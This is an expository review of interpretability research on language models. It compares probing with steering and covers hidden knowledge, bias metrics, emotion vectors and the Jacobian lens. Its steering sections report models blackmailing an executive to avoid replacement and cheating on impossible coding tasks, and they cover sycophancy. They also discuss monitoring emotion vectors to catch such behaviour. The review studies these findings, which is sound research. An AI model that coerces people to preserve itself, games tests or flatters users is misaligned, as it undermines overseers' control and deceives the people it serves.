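The near-perfect probe results are also somewhat suspect. A model at step 1,000 has barely begun to learn, so a probe that already predicts the answer with a score of 0.990 may well be picking up something visible in the prompt.

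### Why a readable direction may fail to steer

A direction that is good for reading need not be good for writing, and a two-neuron example shows why. Let z be the concept of interest, either 1 or −1, and let n be unrelated variation, such as the length of the sentence. The neurons hold

h₁ = z + n

h₂ = n

and the next layer computes the score h₁ + h₂ = z + 2n. The model plainly uses z, since changing z from −1 to 1 raises the score by 2.

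The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels n and returns z exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along this direction by one unit of each coordinate raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, which leaves the score unchanged. Ablating the direction doesn't change the score either. With z = 1 and n = 0.5, ablation turns the state from (1.5, 0.5) into (1, 1), and the score is 2 in both cases. Researchers would find that the probe is perfect but that steering and ablation have no effect, even though the model uses the concept on every input.

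The difference between the average state with z = 1 and the average state with z = −1 points along (1, 0) instead, and adding it does raise the score. So this objection applies most strongly to *Lagged Coupling*, which steered with the weights of a trained probe, and less to studies that steer with differences between averages.

The choice of direction matters in real models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent facts such as "Paris is part of France", then tried to use them to change the model's answer from France to Germany. They found the directions in three ways on Llama 3.1 8B and counted an edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Edits succeeded 16% of the time with directions found by averaging the model's states, 35% with directions from a trained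 classifier, and 56% with directions derived from how the model's earlier layers feed its later ones. Random directions succeeded 0.14% of the time.

Even the best method had large gaps between reading and steering. For kinds of organism in Qwen3 14B, it identified the right category 80% of the time but could change the model's answer only 12% of the time. A mapping learned on one subject, such as places, could often still identify categories in another, such as organisations, but steering success dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs.

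Ravulapalli and Chadha challenge Xun's result most directly, using models from the same Pythia family. Their prompts paired names with tasks, added some distracting words and then asked for one name's task. When the model answered wrongly, they added a vector to its state, pointing from the answer it gave towards the answer the probe read. The vector was half as long as the whole state.

In the final 6.9-billion-parameter model, the edit repaired 100 of 182 errors, and a random vector of the same length repaired 15. In the final 1.4-billion model, the edit repaired 174 of 271 errors, and the random vector repaired 21. At step 1,000, the edit repaired only 3 of 324 errors in the 1.4-billion model. The edits sometimes make correct answers wrong, so accuracy over all prompts is a fairer measure. In the final 1.4-billion model, accuracy rose from 32% to 75%.

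So Pythia models can respond strongly to a direction taken from a probe, at least late in training. The tasks, how the direction is constructed and the size of the edit all differ from Xun's, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that a successful repair doesn't show that the unedited model uses the same direction.

### Readable signals in newer models

The gap between reading and steering has also appeared in several models newer than Pythia, which dates from 2023 and whose largest model is small by current standards. The reason for the gap is not always the same.

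Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the idea from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk to win back a loss on paper, but less once the loss is settled. They gave 756 pairs of prompts to Google's Gemma 3 4B, with each pair differing in whether a gain or loss was still open. They then averaged the model's layer 18 states for each kind of prompt and took the difference between the two averages. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some that another model had written.

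They then added the direction while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered the opposite way, whereas a direction that controlled the wager should have moved it in opposite directions. Without steering, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the signal. After they controlled for the subject and the size of the amounts, this difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

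The finding about this direction is solid, but it is weak evidence that Gemma represents whether a loss is settled and then disregards it when wagering. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model simply to classify outcomes as settled or open. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. Because steering barely changed answers about the distinction itself, the direction may be a poor way to control that information in general. The edit also changed only the last token position, so attention could still retrieve the unedited information from earlier positions, and steering disrupted the format of many answers.

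G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, have a better-controlled case, because one of their two signals worked. They looked at two quantities in Llama-3.1-70B. Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. Both quantities were easy to read from the middle layers. G. and Lindsey sorted states into bins by each quantity and steered towards the average state of each bin.

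If the entropy representation controlled how spread out the prediction was, steering towards a bin with an entropy one unit higher should raise the output's entropy by about one unit. The measured rise per unit was 0.011 on chat text and 0.035 on web text. Across targets from 0 to 0.93, output entropy varied by only 0.04 on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Steering towards higher surprise, by contrast, raised output entropy by roughly the amount of the target.

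The entropy signal may plausibly be a by-product. Other directions would determine which tokens the model favours, and the spread of that prediction would be readable from the state even though nothing downstream depends on it. The entropy edit covered layers 4 to 20 of the model's 80, while the surprise edit covered layers 0 to 39, so more layers remained after the entropy edit that could undo it. However, the entropy edit was three times as strong relative to its target, so a weak edit is unlikely to be the explanation.

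Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that the same information can be unused in one setting and used in another. They studied sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden modes, each of which emits visible symbols with its own frequencies. Language models predict such sequences well from the symbols alone. The study used two kinds of sequence. In one, the modes changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good prediction needed a long history. In the other, the latest symbol was almost enough to identify the mode.

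Researchers tested what Alibaba's Qwen-3-1.7B computes by swapping states between its runs on two sequences. The loosest version of the test replaced the whole state at one position, while the strictest made only the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading.

Even the strictest version worked for the probabilities of the hidden modes, so in this case the direction used to decode them could also be used to change them. A simpler statistic, the prediction from the latest symbol alone, was easy to decode in both kinds of sequence. Swapping it changed the output only where the latest symbol was enough for a good prediction. In the noisy sequences, the swap had essentially no effect, much like changing b in the earlier toy equation when g was 0.

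The effects of swaps also tracked how well the models performed. In the noisy sequences, the statistic that had the strongest effect when swapped was a weighted combination of several recent symbols, and from about the 64th symbol Qwen predicted about as well as a method using that statistic. OLMo-2-1B performed poorly on the task. A probe could still read the hidden modes from it very well, so a probe score alone would have made the model look competent, but replacing even its whole state failed to steer it.

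In the same study, the probe already read the hidden modes well in the first three layers of Qwen on the noisy sequences, yet replacing the entire state there had no effect. Because the edit replaced every direction, choosing the wrong one can't explain the result. The likely reason is that later layers could still look up the original symbols at earlier positions and recompute the answer. A failed edit at one place therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information elsewhere.

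Using a probe, Jung and colleagues could predict the next story event somewhat better from Gemma 4 31B than from OLMo-3.1-32B (average precision 0.75 against 0.70). Steering with the probe's direction changed how many social events OLMo wrote, in both directions at high strengths. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, the same method did not control Gemma, and the reason for this difference is unknown.

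None of these experiments involved the strongest current models, whose weights are closed. They show that the gap is not limited to Pythia, but they don't establish how common it is, because researchers chose the signals and each study defines failure differently.

### Knowledge that a model does not state

Some information can be read from a model's states although the model's answers leave it out or contradict it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this a definition that can be measured. For a factual question, they take pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, score all the answers by some method, and compute

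K = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

K is the share of wrong answers that a method ranks below the correct one, so if the correct answer ranks above three of four wrong ones, K is 0.75. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, including the probability that it calls an answer true when asked, while an internal method may use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

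They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. The internal method was a probe trained on answers to other questions. K was on average 40% higher with the probe, in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

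Calling this "knowledge" may be generous. The probe only had to recognise a correct answer it was given, which is easier than recalling one, and it was trained on labelled examples, unlike the model's own output. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the information. The information can still have consequences if someone outside the model acts on it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% in relative terms over the model's default answer. They estimate that another 40% would be available if the samples included the correct answers.

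Later studies found similar gaps for information supplied in the prompt. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used the same kind of name-and-task prompts as the repair experiment. On prompts that models got wrong, a probe picked the right task about 20 percentage points more often than guessing among the listed tasks would. Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer also helped to flag errors. It improved on the model's own confidence by 0.079 in AUROC, but the entropy of the prediction remained competitive and needs no probe.

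When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the information may still have reached the model's output scores, or logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which option A always has a logit of 0, while option B has a logit of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always chooses A. A probe could read the right answer on every error, but so could anyone who looked at B's logit. Choosing the highest logit discards that information. On the final 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found that a decoder trained on the last internal state did no better on the model's errors than one trained on the logits.

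How far information gets through a model matters in practice, because information that reaches the logits can still appear in sampled answers, and a simple correction may bring it out. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured this in models that identify a speaker's emotion from their voice. The models were right 47% of the time on average, and a probe on the same internal states was right 75% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias towards certain options improved the answers in all ten conditions, so part of the gap came from how the models chose between scores.

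One model, Phi-4-MM, identified the speaker's emotion correctly in 28% of one set of recordings, while the probe reached 72%. The best linear use of the model's option scores would have closed only a small part of that gap, raising accuracy to 35%. Peng and Nuchged then took recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence in different moods and swapped between them the directions that carried emotion outside the option scores. The model's answers usually stayed the same.

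A model can also state every fact correctly and still fail to combine them. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a set of cards with prices, weights and rules about which items go together. Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly but picked a valid combination from eight cards only 20% of the time. In the models they probed, the internal states before the answer contained readable information about which items belonged in the solution, but this was not enough to produce the solution. Inserting states from clean runs at some depths could correct failed decisions, so those states could affect the choice.

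### Bias in representations and bias in decisions

Researchers studying social bias met the same problem before most of this work was done, and with more at stake for the people affected. Bias inside a model is easy to measure. For example, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks whether the vectors for career words lie closer to those for men's names than to those for women's. Researchers hoped that such a score would predict unfair treatment by systems built on those vectors.

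In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared WEAT scores with the fairness of finished systems across several tasks and languages. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they found no correlation or a negative one. They advised against relying on such scores to judge models and recommended measuring bias in the application instead.

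Later results are less uniform. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared internal measures of bias in five language models with the models' bias when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with this occupational bias, while CrowS-Pairs, another popular measure, correlated less strongly.

Part of the original null result seems to come from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application's own test. It found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech. Even where the correlation was good, word vectors with a WEAT score of zero were associated with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a standard accuracy score)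 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

Strong correlations can also be an artefact of shared data. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), one internal measure correlated strongly with biased behaviour when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they computed the internal measure on a different one. The question remains open in current work. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports another negative result, and its review describes bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

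These results are mostly correlations between two scores, so they can't show that biased associations inside a model have no effect on its decisions. An association between names and careers might strongly affect how a system sorts job applications but have no effect when it looks for insults, which would produce these mixed results. An employer or regulator who wants to know how a system treats applicants would still have to test it on applications.

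## Steering experiments: changing a state and watching behaviour

Steering experiments change an internal state directly instead of correlating it with behaviour. The most detailed study, by Sofroniew and colleagues on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested how the same set of directions affected stated preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery. Other researchers have since repeated parts of it on open-weight models, with mixed results.

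### Making 171 emotion vectors

The team began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The team told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

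The researchers turned the stories into vectors in four steps:

1. They ran each story through the model and recorded the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged these activations over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which these varied most, and removed those directions from each vector.

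If mₑ is the average for one emotion, m is the average across emotions, and u₁ to u_K are the neutral directions (each of length one and at right angles to the others), the emotion vector is

v = (mₑ − m) − Σₖ [(mₑ − m)·uₖ] uₖ

The neutral directions together accounted for half of the variation in the neutral dialogues. Removing them reduced noise, but the main findings held without this step.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether such vectors represent emotions or only the vocabulary of emotional stories. It decoded emotions from static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Dropping every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the decoding score by only about one point. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Successful decoding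 therefore doesn't show that a model has more than a list of associated words.

Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence, from prompts whose wording barely changes, that the vectors capture more than vocabulary. As a user reported taking larger doses of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less. Even if the vectors captured only vocabulary, that would not undermine the steering results, because such vectors could still change behaviour.

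### Preferences between activities

The first steering test concerned the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, 4,032 questions in all. They compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping someone defraud elderly people.

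They then measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read each activity. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

To test whether the vectors could change preferences, they steered on the words of half the activities, at a strength of 0.5, and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that starts level with a rival and then gains d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

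p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so its share would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and to about 15% with "hostile".

The team repeated this with 35 vectors. Vectors whose natural activation better predicted preference also moved the scores further in the matching direction when used for steering (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than any single vector's result, because edits that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce this correlation. It is less clear what the edit changed. The edit was applied to the words describing the activity, so the model may have processed them as describing a more pleasant activity.

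### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email agent that could threaten an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers steered the model throughout the task. The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and, for comparison, the impossible list-adding task.

| Edit at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
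| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

The technical paper gives the 22% baseline for this one scenario, while Anthropic's plain-language summary gives it for a set of similar ones.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations in those transcripts. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, because at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

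Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result, which the researchers did not count as blackmail. The blackmail rate can therefore fall even when the model does something at least as harmful.

### Cheating and flattery

Across all seven impossible coding tasks, steering towards "calm" lowered the rate of cheating to about 10%, and steering away from it raised the rate to about 65%. When the model cheated after being steered away from "calm", its output showed signs of emotion, whereas its output was composed when it cheated under "desperate" steering. In the list-adding task, for example, the model steered away from "calm" wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

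A reviewer who looked for agitation would catch this case and miss the "desperate" one. But the "desperate" transcript described the shortcut, so a reviewer who checked the method could still have caught it. Natural rises in the pattern may also produce more visible signs in the transcript than rises caused by steering. When the pattern rose without steering, the model was complaining that the time limit was "unreasonably strict".

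Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use and examining its output more closely when the "desperate" or "angry" vector becomes very active. They also warn against training models not to express emotion, since this might hide the pattern without removing it.

Steering also changed what the model told people. One user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested a test. When steered toward "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it encouraged the belief and called the ability a "profound gift". When steered strongly away from "calm", it told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once.

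In the wider test, steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, while steering away from them made it harsher. So although steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, it is not a general remedy.

### Local patterns and lasting moods

Sofroniew and colleagues found little evidence that the model was in a desperate mood. The vectors are mainly local, meaning they represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is about to write. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to the assistant's. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

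The team also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the emotion 76% of the time when the speaker hid it and 39% of the time when the conversation was neutral, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

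A model could behave consistently over a long conversation without a lasting emotional state, because attention can retrieve emotional information from earlier positions when it is relevant. The team could not rule out a persistent state in a form that their probes cannot detect.

The paper calls these patterns "functional emotions", and one objection to that name is that the patterns are local. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the vectors only modulate output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise finds strong evidence for emotion concepts but not for complete artificial emotions. Both objections seem fair, but they concern what to call the patterns and don't explain the change in blackmail rates.

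### Replications on open-weight models

In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the full 171 emotions and about 205,000 new stories. The correlations were almost the same as in the original experiment, at 0.70 for "content" (used in place of "blissful") and −0.71 for "hostile", but the steering results differed. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

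Hong attributes the reversal to safety training. Positive emotions raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more. This may be right, but an earlier, smaller run on the same model moved preferences in the expected direction for all ten emotions tested, so the reversal seems to depend on details of the procedure as well as on the model. The effects are also tiny. A drop of 4.6 points would change the chance of winning an even contest by less than one percentage point. Hong points out that Llama's scores cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that difference is too small to explain effects about 50 times smaller.

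The blackmail result has held up better. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* used Google's Gemma 3 12B and a direction made from 20 pairs of sentences, where each pair described the same situation once desperately and once calmly. The study also checked whether the output still made sense and compared the strongest edits with random directions of the same size.

| Edit | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
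|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last two rows are not evidence of better behaviour, because a model that writes gibberish can't blackmail anyone. Comparing the calm and random edits at strength 2 is more useful, because only the calm edit stopped blackmail while leaving most outputs coherent. The percentages are consistent with 15 runs per condition. If so, the weaker calm edit cut the number of runs with blackmail from ten to two, which is unlikely to be chance, while the desperate edit raised it only from ten to twelve.

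The study also found a direction that predicted blackmail, but steering with it barely changed the blackmail rate, even though its cosine similarity with the desperate–calm direction was about 0.75. The effect on blackmail may depend on the emotional part of the direction, or the two edits may have had different effects because they used different layers and strengths.

In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, the blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 82% with added calm and 89% with added desperation. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are so small that it would take many runs to distinguish them from chance, and the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

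*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested whether steering changes the emotional tone of text generated by nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. The vectors extracted for opposite emotions did not point in opposite directions, as they would if the vectors were organised from pleasant to unpleasant. Even "happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of at least 0.32 in every model.

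These results suggest that emotion directions can change behaviour in many models, but they don't yet show that the same emotion affects choices the same way in different models.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed information about race and gender from models' internal states while the models screened job applicants. They gave models pairs of applications that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and asked whether to offer an interview.

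With short prompts and an instruction to avoid discrimination, the open-weight models' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points by race or gender. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These larger gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

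Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but it never attributed a decision to race or gender in its written reasoning.

To reduce the gap, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations in a separate set of artificial scenarios. Deleting the directions outright badly damaged some models, so they moved every state to the midpoint between the two groups instead:

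h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here u is the unit vector in the demographic direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. If one group averages 1 and the other 3, then b is 2. The edit changes components of 0.8 and 2.7 to 2 and leaves the rest of each applicant's state the same.

They applied the edit at every token and layer of four open-weight models. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. Although the directions came from explicit demographic labels and names, the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black university, such as Howard or Morehouse. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%, which suggests that it did not simply disrupt the decisions. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell in all four models, from 0.1 points for Mistral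 Small 24B to 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

This is good evidence that the models used demographic information in these decisions, and it is clearer than the correlations between bias scores because the researchers changed the information and measured the decisions in the same task. The commercial models showed similar gaps, but employers who use them through an API can't apply the edit.

Later studies have tested the bias itself more than this remedy. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in Japanese applications even when told to ignore name and gender.

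However, the direction of the bias can change between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023, favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. In principle, moving both groups to the midpoint should work whichever group a model favours, but it would need testing on the newer models.

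### What steering leaves open

A strong edit may create a state that the model never enters on its own. Hong's comparison with the original figures indicates the scale. While Sonnet 4.5 read the 64 activities, the natural activity of the "blissful" vector ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04. These values are cosine similarities, which measure the component along the vector as a share of the state's length. The preference experiment added 0.5, more than ten times the largest natural value. The blackmail experiment added only 0.05, much closer to the natural range, but it did so throughout the task, whereas natural activity rises and falls from token to token.

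Models also differ in how strongly they can be steered before their text stops making sense. When Jeong raised the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from about 15 to 1,870, and the text became incoherent. GPT-2's text remained readable at the same strength. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) deals with this by setting the maximum strength separately for each model, at a level where its text is still coherent, and by using random directions as controls in some experiments.

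Effects also don't always grow in proportion to the edit. Suppose adding δ to a neuron changes a logit by 2δ − δ². An edit of 3 lowers the logit by 3, although extrapolating from very small edits, whose effect is about 2δ, would predict a rise of 6. Something similar happened with "angry" and blackmail. In one of Jeong's tests on GPT-2, a classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 when the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, so a test at the lower strength alone would have missed most of the effect.

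Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, changed individual neurons in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. They used small changes to estimate which neurons would raise the logit of the right answer. Some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates lowered it instead. The effect of changing one neuron also depended on how strongly the researchers had changed another in a different layer.

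Taking these interactions into account made steering much more effective. On six kinds of task whose answers did not appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, Qwen 3 8B got 4% right without examples or steering. Editing the 64 neurons with the highest estimates raised this to 53%. Accuracy reached 87% when Ernst and colleagues still edited 64 neurons but repeatedly adjusted which ones to change and by how much.

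Editing 64 neurons in a single layer also gave good results. Quite different edits can produce the same behaviour, so a successful edit doesn't show how the model normally produces it.

The same problem affects the claim that desperation causes blackmail. Adding the desperation vector shows that it can. Steering away from the vector reduced blackmail from 22% to zero, but subtracting a vector can do more than remove the natural pattern. If the state has a component of 0.02 along the vector, subtracting 0.05 leaves −0.03, while ablation would leave zero. The edit may therefore have stopped blackmail by introducing an opposite state, even if natural desperation contributed little to the original 22%.

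Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence about behaviour without steering. They ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the versions with more "desperate" activity tended to produce more blackmail. With only six versions, something else in the prompts could explain the pattern. The team also says that emotion vectors are only one of several influences on this behaviour. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that ordinary emotional context can change agents' decisions without any steering. This makes it more plausible that emotion vectors affect unsteered behaviour, but a prompt changes many internal states at once, so their effect can't be isolated this way.

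*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) combined steering with removal in models that process both images and text. Steering with emotion vectors changed the emotion that a model identified in 47% of face images on average, but changed its answer about gender in only 2%. Steering with random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the space spanned by six emotion vectors made the model much worse at recognising emotions than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions did. This is evidence that, for this task, the vectors can change the model's answer and that the model normally uses them.

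## Jacobian lens experiments: which states a model can report and reason with

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary, so researchers can examine an internal state without deciding beforehand what to look for. In most of the steering experiments so far, researchers first picked a concept, such as desperation or race, and then looked for its direction. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that these directions carry a small part of the model's internal state, that the model can put this part into words and reason with it, and that most of the model's processing doesn't use these directions.

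### How the lens works

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes it. Each entry is the amount by which one coordinate of the final vector moves per unit of change in one coordinate of the earlier vector. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

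J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and gives one square matrix per layer. To read a state h, researchers multiply it by the matrix and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

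lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

In this formula, norm is the model's usual final rescaling, and W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every token, with the highest scores going to the tokens that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Each row of W·J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector of one token. Researchers can steer with these vectors, ablate them or swap them like any other direction.

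The averaging matters because a state's effect depends on what the model is doing in each context. Suppose a state represents spiders. In a question about legs, strengthening it raises the logit of "eight" by 1.2 and the logit of "spider" by 0.5. It raises "spider" by 1.0 in a story set in an attic and by 0.6 in an article about silk, and doesn't change "eight" in either. Someone who looked only at the question would label the state "eight". Averaged over the three contexts, "spider" gets 0.7 and "eight" gets 0.4, and adding more unrelated contexts would bring "eight" close to zero. The average therefore favours words that the state could lead the model to write in many situations, even if the model isn't about to write them in this one.

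Two older methods lack this feature. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate layer, which works well late in the network but often gives meaningless fragments earlier. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On one prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because ablating its directions on two-step questions changed the output about twice as much as ablating those of the other lenses.

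J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, they often show concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the next token. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

### What counts as the J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any state at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. A state lies in the J-space if, for some choice of k J-lens vectors,

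h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no a below zero

where k is usually at most 25. For any other state, the nearest point of this form is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. As the independent explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out, the J-space is not a separate compartment in the network, despite its name. The same units carry both components.

The researchers rebuilt states by adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next vector helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically reached that point after about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

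The boundary between what counts as inside and outside the J-space still depends on k. Suppose a model has only two J-lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state is (3, 1). If k is 1, the nearest point in the J-space is (3, 0), and the remaining (0, 1) counts as outside. If k is 2, nothing is outside. The main experiments set k to 16 in one case and 25 in another, so their reported shares of variance are not directly comparable.

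### Which part of a concept the model reports

J-lens vectors unsurprisingly influence a model's output, since the lens selects them for their effect on words. For example, replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in Sonnet 4.5's internal state changed the sport it named. Testing whether the rest of a concept's representation would have the same effect is more informative.

The researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item in a category and names it, swapping one component at a time for that of a new item and scaling all edits to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new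 item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

The 5% may depend on the J-space, because later layers could use the remainder to rebuild the concept in it. Holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values reduced the success rate to zero.

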